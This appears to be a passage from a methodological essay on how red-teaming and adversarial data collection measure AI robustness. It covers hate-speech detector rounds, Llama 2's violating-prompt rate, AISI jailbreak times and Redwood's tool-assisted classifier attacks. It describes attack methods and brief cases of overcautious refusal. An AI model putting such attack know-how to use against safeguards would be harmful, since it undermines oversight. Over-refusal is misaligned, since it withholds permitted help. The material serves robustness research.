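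The training recipe is one possible explanation. To build M3, the team repeated round two's entries 100 times in the training data. For M4, it kept all of that data and added only one copy of round three's entries, because adding more, up to 200, did not improve performance on the development set. Round three's entries therefore made up well under 1% of M4's training examples.

The attacks seem to have become a little harder. Of the seven tested models that had trained on neither round three nor round four, six scored one to five points lower on round four than on round three, on both the test and development sets. A slightly better model facing slightly harder attacks would produce the flat rate, so the rate hides a gain, but probably a small one. Round four's annotators would probably have fooled M3 29% or 30% of the time instead of 27.7%.

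It also hides changes in opposite directions. Between rounds three and four, the share of hateful messages that fooled the detector fell for four of the five types, including animosity (abuse expressed indirectly), which fell from 53.8% to 44.5%. Only threats rose, from 17.7% to 18.3%. Weighted by how common each type was, the share for all hateful messages fell by about three points. Since half of the messages were harmless and the total didn't change, the share for harmless messages must have risen by about three points. The round-four instruction to look for difficult harmless messages may well be the cause.

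Disputed labels may also keep the rate from falling further. In round four, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.52 for the original entries. Expert annotators reviewed 967 entries after validation, but even a good detector can be marked wrong on a message that reasonable people judge differently. Phang and colleagues saw a related effect in their filtered tests, where stronger filters left behind more of the examples that annotators had disagreed about.

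### Attacks by people the model had not learned from

The same data can also inflate a model's scores if the same people write the training and test messages, because the model can learn how those people write. To guard against this, the team tested the model on messages from annotators who had written none of the training messages, but it did not report how much this changed the scores.

The idea for this check came from research on language tests that crowd workers write. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained models on examples from some writers, tested them on examples from others, and found that the models sometimes did not generalise to the new writers. They also tested whether a model could predict which of the most productive writers had written an example.

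Comparing the hate-speech project's development and test sets gives a rough estimate of the effect, if the development sets share their annotators with the training data. On round two, the six models trained on that round scored seven to eight points lower on the test set than on the development set. Six models not trained on it also dropped, by just under three points on average, so part of the gap came from the test set being harder. The remaining gap of about five points could come from the trained models having learned the annotators' habits. The same calculation for round three gives only about one point, so the estimate is uncertain.

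This matters for fooling rates because the returning annotators had more practice but faced a detector that the team had retrained on their earlier messages. The ten annotators who joined late had less practice, but the detector had been trained on fewer examples of their style, or none. Their arrival could have raised or lowered the rate.

*Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) labels every entry with its round, its annotator and whether it is an original or a perturbation. Anyone who reruns the detectors on these entries could compare new annotators with experienced ones, or exclude the perturbations. The documented columns do not record whether an entry fooled the detector it targeted, so nobody can recompute the fooling rates from the published file alone.

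### Two outside checks

The team also ran its detectors on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short messages that test 18 kinds of hateful expression and 11 harmless contrasts. HateCheck's creators did not target any of these models, so the selection effect is absent. The test set also stays the same when the attackers change. Overall accuracy rose from 60% for M1 to 95% for M4. Google's Perspective, the best of the four detectors that HateCheck's creators tested, scored 77%.

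HateCheck also helps to explain M2's mixed results. M2 recognised 91% of the hateful messages but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than M1 did. Some of its progress had come from labelling more text as hateful.

The rise of 35 points is much larger than M4's lead over M1 on round four's attacks, which is 15 points on the test set and 21 on the development set. One likely reason is that round two's pivots exploit many of the same weaknesses that HateCheck tests, as the team itself cautions. After removing capitals and punctuation, the team found 21 matches between the two collections. So few copies can't explain the rise, but a detector can learn a type of sentence without seeing the exact sentence. When Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained detectors directly on HateCheck-style tests in *Checking HateCheck*, the detectors overfitted to HateCheck's style and did worse on ordinary hate-speech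 data. M4 also improved on human attacks, so its gain doesn't come only from learning HateCheck's types of sentence, but 35 points probably overstates it. The team adds that a high score on HateCheck shows only the absence of particular weaknesses.

The later emoji rounds provide a check on the fooling rate as a measure. Kirk and colleagues asked ten trained annotators to attack a newer detector, trained on the public datasets and all four earlier rounds, using at least one emoji in every entry. For example, a threat might replace the verb with a knife emoji. The detector scored an F1 of 0.85 on the test sets from the four text rounds, but the annotators fooled it more than 60% of the time, more often than the earlier annotators had fooled M1.

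After four rounds of retraining, annotators fooled the detector more often than at the start because the emoji requirement had directed them to a kind of message that was rare in its training data. The detector's F1 on the emoji test sets was only 0.49. Retraining on about 2,000 emoji entries raised that score to 0.77, and the fooling rate fell by 24 points in the next round. F1 on the older text attacks slipped only from 0.85 to 0.84.

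## Expert hours needed to find a break: Llama 2 and the UK AI Security Institute

The hate-speech team kept its old detectors and attacks, so it could check the falling fooling rate against tests in which every detector faced the same messages. Two widely quoted robustness figures for language models lack such a check. Both measure how much time attackers need to find a break rather than the share of attempts that succeed.

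### Llama 2's violating prompts per hour

Before Meta released its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, people attacked each new internal version over several months. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's robustness, γ, as the average number of prompts per person per hour that drew a response violating Meta's rules. Despite the name, a higher γ means a weaker model. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so the time an attacker needed per violating prompt rose from about 33 minutes to about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

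Counting by the hour makes attackers' speed matter. If a person makes n tries an hour and each succeeds with probability p, then

γ = n × p

At a 15% success rate, twelve tries an hour give 1.8 successes and three give 0.45. Switching from five-minute attacks to twenty-minute ones could produce Meta's whole result against an unchanged model, unless the longer attacks worked better. The red-teamers did use both extended dialogues and shorter attacks, but the paper doesn't report the number of tries an hour (n) or the mix of attacks in each round. If n stayed the same, the success rate per try (p) fell fourfold, a change of at least 1.4 on the logit scale.

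In total, over 350 people took part in Meta's red-teaming, including employees, contractors and outside vendors, with specialists in fields from cybersecurity to creative writing. Each person joined a subteam focused on one risk category or attack method. Touvron and colleagues don't say who attacked the 7B model in each round, how experienced they were or how many hours they spent. They also don't report anyone attacking an old version alongside a new one.

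Turnover alone could also produce the whole fall. If a third of the people in an early round each found 4.5 violating prompts an hour and the rest each found 0.45, γ would be 1.8, and it would drop to 0.45 once the more productive third left.

Random variation in the number of breaks is a less likely explanation. If each round had lasted only 20 person-hours, the rates would mean 36 breaks in the early round and 9 in the late one. That gap is too large to attribute to chance if breaks occur independently. A change in judging is harder to rule out. Attackers rated the risk in their own dialogues on a five-point scale. If γ depends on those ratings, stricter rating would also have lowered it.

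Still, the model very probably did improve. Meta trained later versions on data from the exercises and reduced weaknesses that red-teamers had described in early models. Some of the gain may have come from the model refusing more requests of every kind, since Meta acknowledged that the safety training sometimes made the models too cautious.

### The 90% rejection rate

Meta also collected the prompts that had drawn violations in earlier exercises and tested each new candidate model on them. On average, a new model handled 90% of them safely. Like the hate-speech test sets, these prompts are a replay set, so changes in the attackers can't affect the result. But the figure may be inflated, because data from the same exercises went into training and the paper does not mention holding back the test prompts.

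Randomness in the model's answers can also inflate the figure. Chat models usually choose their words partly by chance, so a prompt that draws a violation once may draw a refusal the next time. Suppose every prompt in the set has a 30% chance of drawing a violation from the old model, and each was included because it succeeded once. If Meta reran the set on the same model, 70% of the prompts would fail, giving a 70% rejection rate without any change to the model. Running the old model again alongside the new one would show how much of the 90% arises this way, but Touvron and colleagues give no such baseline.

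The 90% is also hard to reconcile with the fall in γ. If attackers had kept writing the same kinds of prompts and nine in ten had stopped working, a single retraining would have cut γ from 1.8 to 0.18. Several retrainings cut it only to 0.45. The comparison is rough, because the 90% is an average and may cover models of other sizes. Most likely, attackers moved on to new kinds of prompts, or retraining worked better against the recorded prompts than against similar ones. In both cases, the 90% overstates how well a new model would resist new attacks.

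### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, looks for universal jailbreaks. These are single attacks that work across a range of requests a system should refuse, so they are much rarer than the individual violations that Meta counted. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two unnamed systems on requests about biological misuse. Breaking the older system took 10 minutes of expert time. Breaking the newer one, released six months later, took over 7 hours, or about 42 times as long, which the Institute rounds to 40.

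The two attacks performed about equally well, so a stricter standard for success probably doesn't explain the difference in time. But on the older system, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes leave out whatever time someone else spent inventing it. The 7 hours include developing a new attack.

Without the public attack, the older system might also have taken hours to break. In the extreme case it would have taken seven, and the whole 40-fold gain would come from blocking one known attack. That would still be useful, since many would-be attackers can copy a method but not invent one, but it would be a much narrower achievement than making every attack 40 times harder to find. Likewise, if someone published the new attack before the developer had blocked it, the next person might need only minutes to break the newer system, rather than seven hours.

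The report doesn't give the number of experts or attempts behind either time, or identify who did each test. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the Institute, describes both results as his team's work. Two unrelated groups are therefore unlikely to have done the tests, but different members of the team may have. Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

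If each time comes from one search, luck could account for much of the ratio. Suppose that every minute of searching has the same chance of success, whatever has happened before. For two equally robust systems, the probability that the search on the newer one takes at least k times as long as the search on the older one is then

1 / (1 + k)

With k = 42 this is 2.3%, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The size of the gain would still be almost unknown, because the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. Experts build on what they have already learned about a system, which probably makes real searches less variable than this. But the Institute chose the pair as an example of progress, which makes an unusually large ratio more likely.

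It is also unclear whether the systems came from the same developer. The difference between companies can be as large as the difference between the two tests. Davies mentions recent models from different providers that took about 30 minutes and about five hours to break, a tenfold gap. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of attacking four models varied more than a hundredfold when the research organisation FAR.AI tested them under identical conditions. If the Institute's older system came from a company with weak safeguards and the newer one from a company with strong safeguards, the 40-fold figure would partly reflect the difference between the companies.

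The time needed to find a break also depends on the type of request. For one model, Davies gives about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The Institute warns that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and categories it measures.

As the figure spread, accounts of it gradually dropped these qualifications. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* still refers to two models and adds that the progress is not universal. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". Computer Weekly reports that the increase took place "across multiple model generations", which suggests a trend over several measurements, although the published comparison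 has only two.

### How much the attackers would have had to change

Let an attacker's productivity be the number of breaks they would find per hour against one fixed model. If a more robust model slows all attackers by the same factor, then

real gain = measured ratio × (later productivity ÷ earlier productivity)

| Measure | Measured ratio | Real gain if later attackers were twice as productive | Real gain if they were half as productive | Later productivity that would produce the ratio with an unchanged model |
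|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating prompts per hour, Llama 2 7B | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1/4 of the earlier level |
| Time to a universal jailbreak, the Institute's two systems | 42 | 84 | 21 | 1/42 of the earlier level |

A fourfold change in attackers' speed is well within the range seen in other experiments. In *Models in the Loop*, a text generator cut the time per validated break to about a seventh while the model stayed the same, so taking such a tool away would more than account for Meta's result. A 42-fold change would take nearly two effects of that size multiplied together. Fatigue or ordinary differences in skill seem unlikely to produce that, but having or lacking a ready-made attack could.

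Both figures probably understate the gain in robustness. Red-teamers who returned for later rounds of the Llama 2 exercises had practiced on earlier versions, and the Institute's team had six more months of experience when it tested the newer system. Davies says that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. If the attackers did improve, then with their earlier skills the Institute's team would have needed more than seven hours on the newer system, and the Llama 2 red-teamers would have found fewer than 0.45 violating prompts an hour.

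The figures are too high if the later attackers were weaker or less motivated. Meta could have relied on specialists early on and general contractors later. The Institute could have assigned the newer system to a team member who knew less about its type of safeguard or had less reason to hurry. Access can also change, because the Institute sometimes tests systems before release or with safeguards that differ from the public version's. The report doesn't specify what access its experts had in these two tests.

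In the Institute's result, the attackers seem more likely to have gained experience, since the same team did both tests and had been doing this work continuously. Nobody measured the team's improvement, though.

 Random assignment of attackers to the old and new systems would have balanced such differences on average, but neither organisation reports using it.

As of late September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had not posted an update to the 40-fold comparison on its red-team blog. In February, the Institute had introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If its experts now use such tools, their hours are no longer comparable with those from 2025, because software does part of the work. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of OpenAI's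 GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. Those attacks concerned hacking, so they can't extend the 40-fold comparison, which is about biology.

### When nobody finds a break

OpenAI expects that any model will probably have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. As developers get better at this, tests will more often end before anyone finds one.

An expert who gives up after ten hours has shown only that this search would have taken longer. Statisticians call such a time censored. Medical trials have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end, because researchers know only that they survived at least that long.

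Suppose five experts get ten hours each to attack a system. Three find a break, after 2, 4 and 6 hours, and two find nothing. The successful searches took 4 hours on average, but that figure ignores the two longest searches. Counting those two as ten hours each raises the average to 6.4 hours, which is still too low because neither expert had found a break when time ran out. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the best estimate is the total of 32 hours divided by three breaks, or 10.7 hours per break. The median is 6 hours even without that assumption, because three of the five experts succeeded within 6 hours and the other two would have needed more than ten.

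Meta's γ works well for unsuccessful searches, as long as the average includes people who found nothing. The Institute's two times are not censored, because its experts eventually broke both systems. They have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested.

Censoring makes before-and-after comparisons depend on how long the evaluator is willing to search. If an old version breaks after two hours and the new one survives a ten-hour search, the ratio of search times is at least five. If the evaluator had searched for twenty hours and still found nothing, the minimum ratio would have been ten. The model's true improvement could even be less than fivefold, because one search can be unlucky. With a constant chance of success per hour, a system that takes five hours to break on average would survive a ten-hour search 14% of the time.

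FAR.AI's tests, which measure attack effort in dollars, have the same limit. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The gap between the two pairs is therefore at least 47-fold and could be far larger. The result doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust. If their successors also survive $14,000 worth of attacks, that won't show whether they are more robust than the current models.

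## Twenty rounds with an unchanged model alongside

Meta and the UK AI Security Institute could have checked how much their attackers had changed by having some attack the old system while others attacked the new one, but neither reports doing so. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, by Eric Wallace and three colleagues, describes a crowdsourcing experiment that included a version of this check.

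As in Adversarial NLI, crowd workers wrote sentences and a model judged whether each one followed from a paragraph. Three groups worked in parallel for 20 rounds, and each group wrote 550 examples per round, for a total of 11,000 per group. One group wrote without any model. Another attacked a model that the researchers never changed. The third attacked a copy of that model, which the researchers retrained after every round.

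The fooling rate stayed roughly constant for the static model and fell for the retrained one.

The people attacking the static model form a frozen-model arm, a parallel group used to measure how attackers change when the model does not. If crowd workers in general had become bored or careless over the 20 rounds, both groups' fooling rates should have fallen. The groups worked at the same time of day, so differences between morning and evening workers could not favour one of them. Each person could join only one group, so nobody could use lessons learned on one model against the other.

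### Subtracting one change from the other

Let F be the fooling rate in the frozen arm and R the rate in the retrained arm. In the a − r equation, the frozen arm's robustness r never changes, so any change in its logit comes from the attackers:

logit(F₂₀) − logit(F₁) = change in a, frozen arm

In the retrained arm, both terms can change:

logit(R₂₀) − logit(R₁) = change in a, retrained arm − gain in r

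If the attackers' skill changed by the same amount in both arms, subtracting the lower line from the upper one removes it and leaves the gain in robustness:

gain in r = [logit(F₂₀) − logit(F₁)] − [logit(R₂₀) − logit(R₁)]

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. They use it, for example, to compare wages in states that raised their minimum wage with wages in states that didn't. It depends on a condition called parallel trends. As Roth and Sant'Anna define it in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020), the average outcome in the two groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had received the treatment, which here is retraining.

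Wallace and colleagues show their fooling rates only in a graph, so the numbers below are invented. The retrained arm is the same in every row.

| Frozen arm, round 1 to round 20 | Retrained arm, round 1 to round 20 | Gain from the retrained arm alone | Gain after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 40% | 40% to 20% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 40% to 50% | 40% to 20% | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| 40% to 30% | 40% to 20% | 0.98 | 0.54 |

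The top row shows the pattern that Wallace and colleagues observed. When the frozen arm is flat, subtracting it gives the developer the same figure as a plain before-and-after comparison, but the frozen arm provides a reason to believe that figure. In Adversarial NLI, a fall of similar size (0.94) could have come partly from the attackers, and there was no second group to check against.

Including the unchanged model makes the estimate less precise, because the calculation now uses four measured rates instead of two. If each of the 550 examples counts as one independent try, the 95% margin of error in the top row grows from about ±0.27 to ±0.36. The true margin is probably wider, since examples by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. If 20 different people wrote the examples in each round, and the outcomes of one person's examples had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would be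 about ±0.69, and the gain could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the ups and downs between rounds to differences among the workers. The two arms had entirely different workers, 104 people in one and 121 in the other, and subtracting one arm's results from the other's removes only the effects they share. If an unusually skilled group joins the frozen arm in round 20, their skill distorts the estimate of the other model's robustness. Fitting a straight line through all 20 rounds roughly halves this kind of error compared with using only the first and last.

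But a straight line is suitable only if progress is steady, and there is some theoretical reason to doubt that it is. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied a mathematical model in which data collection and retraining alternate. They proved that performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. If the gains come early, it would be better to compare the two arms' average levels after the first few rounds.

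### Percentage points or logits

The choice of scale can matter as much as the noise. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that trends which are parallel in an outcome's ordinary units will generally not be parallel in its logarithm. Similarly, trends that are parallel in percentages will generally not be parallel in logits.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the frozen arm goes from 10% to 20% and the retrained arm from 50% to 62%. In percentage points, the retrained arm rose by two more than the frozen arm, so retraining appears to have made the model slightly weaker. On the logit scale, the frozen arm rose by 0.81 and the retrained arm by 0.49, so retraining appears to have made the model more robust by 0.32. The two answers differ because they rest on different guesses about how the retrained arm's attackers would have done against the old model. They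 would have reached 60% if practice adds the same number of percentage points for everybody, or 69% if it multiplies everybody's odds by the same factor.

Each attack either fools the model or doesn't, and Roth and Sant'Anna show that parallel trends in a yes-or-no outcome survive any relabelling of the two results. Their finding doesn't cover the logit, which transforms a whole group's rate rather than individual results.

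They also show when the scale stops mattering. One such case is random assignment, where both groups would have had the same results without the treatment. The developer can then compare the two arms' last rounds and ignore round one. Wallace and colleagues don't report assigning workers at random, but both arms began with the same model, so a developer can at least use the first round to check whether the two pools of attackers began level. Any gap in that round must come from the attackers or from chance. If there is no gap, both scales give the same prediction for the last round.

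The last round also compares two models head to head, with people attacking both at the same time. In a keynote abstract in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), Bowman argues that adversarial collection works better for such comparisons than for building fixed benchmarks.

### Why the frozen arm might be flat

A flat rate in the frozen arm could mean that nobody learned anything, or that people learned and left and beginners took their place.

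The workers had time to learn, averaging 106 examples each in one arm and 91 in the other, although a few people may have written most of them, as happened at Anthropic. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, the only annotator whose success rate seemed to rise wrote just 49 questions.

Suppose everyone fools the static model 30% of the time in their first round, 40% in their second and 50% in their third, and then quits. Once each round has equal numbers of people at all three stages, the overall rate stays at 40%, even though every attacker improves by 0.85 on the logit scale from their first round to their third. Everyone is new in round one, so the rate should climb during the first three rounds before it levels off. It would be flat from the start only through a further coincidence, such as unusually able people signing up first.

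That coincidence is plausible. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) describes the same problem in a study of how Napster, an early file-sharing service, affected music sales. Early internet users tended to be younger, richer and more technically skilled than later ones. Many of the later users would have spent less on recorded music anyway, so someone comparing internet users before and after Napster could blame the service for a fall in spending caused by a change in who was online.

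The subtraction works whether the frozen arm was flat because nobody learned or because learning and turnover cancelled out, provided the same thing happened in the other arm. Equal turnover is less plausible than equal learning. Retraining makes the task harder in one arm only, which may affect who stays. Weak attackers may give up once they stop succeeding, which leaves a stronger pool and hides some of the model's improvement. If successful attacks earn a bonus, the best attackers may instead move to better-paid work, making the model look more robust than it is. Random assignment at the start would not prevent this, because people leave afterwards.

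Suppose skilled attackers succeed 60% of the time and ordinary ones 20%. At first, each kind writes half of the examples in both arms, so both arms have a 40% success rate. By the last round, skilled attackers write only a quarter of the examples in the retrained arm, so its rate falls to 30%, while the frozen arm stays at 40%. The calculation gives a gain of 0.44 even though the retrained model has not improved.

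Sant'Anna and Xu correct for such changes by comparing similar people. For each kind of person attacking the retrained model in the late rounds, the analyst predicts a success rate against the original model. To do this, the analyst takes the early rate of similar people in the retrained arm and adds the change among similar people in the frozen arm. In the example, that gives 60% for skilled attackers and 20% for ordinary ones. Since a quarter of the examples come from skilled attackers, the predicted overall rate is 30%. This matches the rate observed in the retrained arm, so the correction removes the false gain.

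The method needs a record of the relevant traits and comparable people in both arms, both early and late. The second requirement is a problem in red-teaming. An analyst can adjust for a trait such as previous experience with language models, but not for practice gained during the experiment, because nobody has any in round one. A cruder alternative would be to count only the first few examples each person ever wrote. Newcomers in round 20 have had no more practice than newcomers in round one, so this would remove the effect of learning, though not differences in who signs up.

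Turnover would still have to be extreme to explain a large fall by itself. In the example, the retrained arm could go from 40% to 20% without any change in the model only if every skilled attacker left that arm while the frozen arm kept its usual mix of attackers.

### The two arms may learn different things

Even if no workers left, the trends might not be parallel, because knowledge of one model's weaknesses, unlike general skill, builds up only while that model stays the same. In the frozen arm, a wording that fools the model in round 2 will still fool it in round 20, so workers can reuse it and build on it. In the retrained arm, the same wording may stop working within a round.

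These invented numbers reproduce the pattern Wallace and colleagues saw. In both arms, practice adds 0.3 in general skill, and weaker newcomers subtract 0.8. In the frozen arm, workers also gain 0.5 from knowing the model, which cancels the other two changes and keeps the rate at 40%. In the retrained arm, that knowledge keeps going out of date and adds nothing. If retraining has made the model 0.6 harder to break for someone who knows neither version, the retrained arm's rate falls to 18%. The calculation then gives a gain of 1.1, nearly twice the real 0.6.

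Whether the extra 0.5 counts as an error depends on what the developer wants to know. Frequent retraining makes what attackers have learned less useful, and a company that updates its model every week can reasonably include that benefit. But the benefit depends on continued updates, so the 0.5 will gradually disappear if the company stops at round 20 and leaves the final model in public use.

The bias could also go the other way. People facing a model that keeps changing have to keep looking for new weaknesses, which may be better training than repeating an attack that already works. They would then gain more general skill than the people in the frozen arm, and the calculation would understate the model's improvement.

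The attacks in the two arms did diverge over the rounds. Wallace and colleagues also found that examples from the retrained arm were harder, and more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure, than those from the group that wrote without a model. This fits a continuing search for new weaknesses. However, people might write more varied examples against any model, so the comparison with the no-model group can't show how much of the variety came from retraining. It would have helped to have both arms attack the original model in a final session. If they had done equally well, there would be much less reason to worry about what each had learned.

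### A test that no crowd worker wrote

A separate test suggests that the retrained arm produced useful data. Experts wrote 1,000 test examples, and somewhat fewer remained after filtering. Models trained on all 20 rounds of data from the retrained arm made 26% fewer errors on this test set than models trained on the examples written without a model. This is a relative reduction, so 200 errors per 1,000 examples would fall to 148.

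Both models answered the same questions, so changes among the crowd workers between rounds could not make the test easier for one model than for the other. Their training sets were also the same size. One likely reason for the difference is that the retrained model's examples contained fewer annotation artifacts, which are accidental clues to the right answer, such as a writer's habit of putting "never" into false sentences. A model that relies on these clues will do badly when other people write the questions.

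Given this result, the retrained model very probably did improve, and the fooling rate did not fall only because the attackers got worse. Bored or unskilled attackers would probably have written easy, repetitive examples, and training on those should not have produced a clear advantage on questions from experts.

It is much less informative about the size or timing of the improvement. The training data included the early rounds, which could have supplied most of the benefit. The 26% also compares the retrained arm with people who had no model to attack, so part of the advantage may come from simply having a model to attack. All of the training examples concerned a small set of paragraphs, and a model trained on thousands of sentences about them may be harder to fool on those paragraphs than on new ones.

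The test also doesn't measure resistance to attack, because its questions stay the same whatever the model gets wrong. Two models could each fail on 10% of the test, one making mistakes with no obvious pattern and the other failing only on sentences that compare two dates, but on nearly all of those. A person who discovered the problem with dates could then fool the second model almost every time, even though both models have the same score.

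A fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses that an adaptive attacker would find. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), an automated attacker targeted AI agents connected to workplace software and could revise a failed attack up to four times. These adaptive attacks succeeded 8.3 percentage points more often than fixed ones. Successful attacks took an average of 1.07 attempts against Gemini 3 Flash and 2.41 against GPT-5.4, so a test that allowed only one attempt would have overstated GPT-5.4's safety more than Gemini 3 Flash's.

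## Contractors assigned at random to old and new classifiers

In the 20-round experiment, different people attacked the frozen and retrained models, so one model could have faced better attackers. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the same contractors attacked old and new versions of a classifier over the same 14 days.

The researchers worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab. Their system continued fan-fiction stories. A language model generated a fourth sentence from the three before it, and a classifier rejected any sentence that seemed to introduce an injury to a character. A break was a passage whose last sentence did involve an injury but got past the classifier.

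Redwood compared four classifiers, each trained on 166,210 labelled passages. The total stayed the same because each batch of attacks added for the later classifiers replaced an equal number of ordinary passages.

| Classifier | Attacks in its training data |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Manual | 1,492 passages that contractors wrote by hand |
| Paraphrase | The same, plus 12,514 rewordings by the language model GPT-3 |
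| Final | All of these, plus 4,904 rewrites that contractors made with a tool |

The tool gave a contractor a passage containing an injury, and the contractor's task was to edit it until the classifier's score fell below a limit. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, listing first those that lowered it most. In one example from the paper, a character searches for a survivor among a hundred bodies. Over 23 minutes, the contractor changed binoculars to a rifle and rubble to overgrowth, and the classifier's estimated probability of an injury fell from 67% to 0.2%.

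### Random days, hidden names and equal hours

For the final test, Redwood gave each contractor the four classifiers in a random order. Contractors switched classifiers every working day and spent at least three days on each. A skilled attacker therefore shortened the time to break all four, rather than making just one look weak.

Switching classifiers daily in a random order limits the bias from practice, because each classifier gets a similar mix of early and late days. Suppose everyone had instead attacked the baseline for seven days and the final classifier for the next seven, and that practice let them find 3% more breaks per hour each day. They would have been 23% more productive in the second week, so a true doubling of the time per break would have looked like a rise of only 63%.

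Redwood's training data show what a simple before-and-after comparison would have looked like. According to an earlier draft of the paper, the time per attack rose from 13 minutes to 22 when the researchers replaced the target model partway through collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. But they were also giving contractors feedback, and the share of rewrites that labellers accepted as injurious rose from 40% to 70% over the collection period, so these figures can't show how much harder the new model was to break.

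Contractors also didn't know which classifier they faced. Someone who knows they are attacking the toughest version may give up early or work harder. The classifiers had slightly different limits, between 0.17% and 0.21%, but the interface rescaled the scores so that the limit always appeared as 5%. This blinding was probably imperfect, since a contractor who suddenly needed twice as long could guess why. A separate pair of contractors judged the rewrites, and a third settled disagreements.

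Redwood had contractors spend about the same amount of time attacking each classifier, rather than collect the same number of breaks. A quota of 300 breaks each would have taken twice as many hours for the final classifier as for the baseline. Contractors would have finished with the easy classifiers and spent the last days on the hard one, when they were most practised or most tired. That would have undone the benefit of the random order. If a classifier were nearly unbreakable, contractors might also never fill its quota.

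Contractors clocked in and out, and the clock stopped after five minutes of inactivity. The time per break is the total clocked time divided by the number of confirmed breaks, so it includes time spent on unsuccessful searches, as Meta's γ does. It may miss some long pauses for thought, which were perhaps more common on the harder classifiers.

### Twice as long per break

The brackets in the table hold 95% confidence intervals.

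| | Baseline, minutes per break | Final, minutes per break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) | 2.0 |
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.5) |

With the tool, the separate intervals imply a ratio of about 1.8 to 2.3. The figures without the tool come from a smaller experiment and are much less certain. In one published version of their abstract, Ziegler and colleagues state that the time without tools tripled, which is consistent with the interval but not with the averages.

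Chance is unlikely to explain the doubling. Labellers judged 84% of the main test's 1,584 rewrites injurious, which makes about 1,330 breaks. If breaking the manual and paraphrase classifiers took between 13 and 26 minutes per break, each of the four classifiers received roughly 80 to 115 hours of attacks.

The intervals don't account for variation between trained copies of a classifier. Redwood trained 25 copies of each classifier with different settings and random seeds, but tested only the best copy of each. Another copy might have been somewhat easier or harder to break, so the evidence for the doubling is stronger for these two classifiers than for the training method.

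A classifier can also become harder to fool by rejecting more of everything, as Llama 2 may have done after Meta's safety training. On ordinary stories, though, the final classifier rejected 24.5% of harmless sentences, slightly less than the baseline's 25.5%. The two classifiers also missed the same number of injuries in those stories, two out of 2,447 each.

Changing the tools between versions would have distorted this result. If contractors had received the tool only for the final classifier, the time per break would have risen from 20 minutes to 26. If they had lost it between versions, the time would have risen from 13 minutes to 44.

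Redwood's first estimate of the tool's effect was far too high. In an informal trial, one contractor found a break every 20 minutes with the tool and only one in 3.5 hours without it, a tenfold difference. In the later experiment, the difference was 1.5-fold for the baseline classifier and 1.7-fold for the final one. These results conflict less than they seem to, because one break in 3.5 hours is compatible with a true average as short as 38 minutes if the chance of success per minute is constant.

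### Running each classifier's attacks on the others

Redwood also ran the attacks aimed at each classifier on the other three. Each classifier missed every attack aimed at it, because the tool accepted only passages that got past that classifier. This is an extreme case of the selection effect in the hate-speech rounds.

Testing each of two classifiers on attacks chosen to fool the other largely avoids the problem. Later classifiers caught most of the attacks aimed at earlier ones, but earlier classifiers missed most of the attacks aimed at later ones.

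Suppose the baseline has two weaknesses, figurative language and hints about past events, and contractors use each half of the time. If retraining fixes the first and leaves the second, the final classifier will catch half of the attacks aimed at the baseline. The baseline will miss every attack aimed at the final classifier, because all of them use hints. If retraining instead fixes one weakness and creates another, the baseline will catch the attacks that use the new one. Redwood's results look much more like the first case than the second, so most of the weaknesses that contractors found in the later classifiers were probably already present in the baseline.

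Subtler attacks could produce the same pattern. Contractors had to work harder to fool the final classifier, and a passage obscure enough to fool it may also fool the baseline, whatever weakness it exploits. The final classifier would still be more robust than the baseline, but its weaknesses might not be ones the baseline had. Neither explanation covers weaknesses that no contractor looked for.

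Switching contractors between classifiers each day may have slightly inflated the doubling. A trick found on the final classifier would usually work on the baseline the next day, but a trick found on the baseline would often fail on the final classifier, so switching helped attacks on the baseline more. The ratio might have been smaller if each contractor had attacked only one classifier.

### Familiar attacks and familiar attackers

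Contractors tested the final classifier by rewriting new passages, but they used the same tool that had been used to make thousands of the rewrites in its training data. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the paper's lead author said that the project had made gains against the kinds of attack in the training data, but probably much less progress against others.

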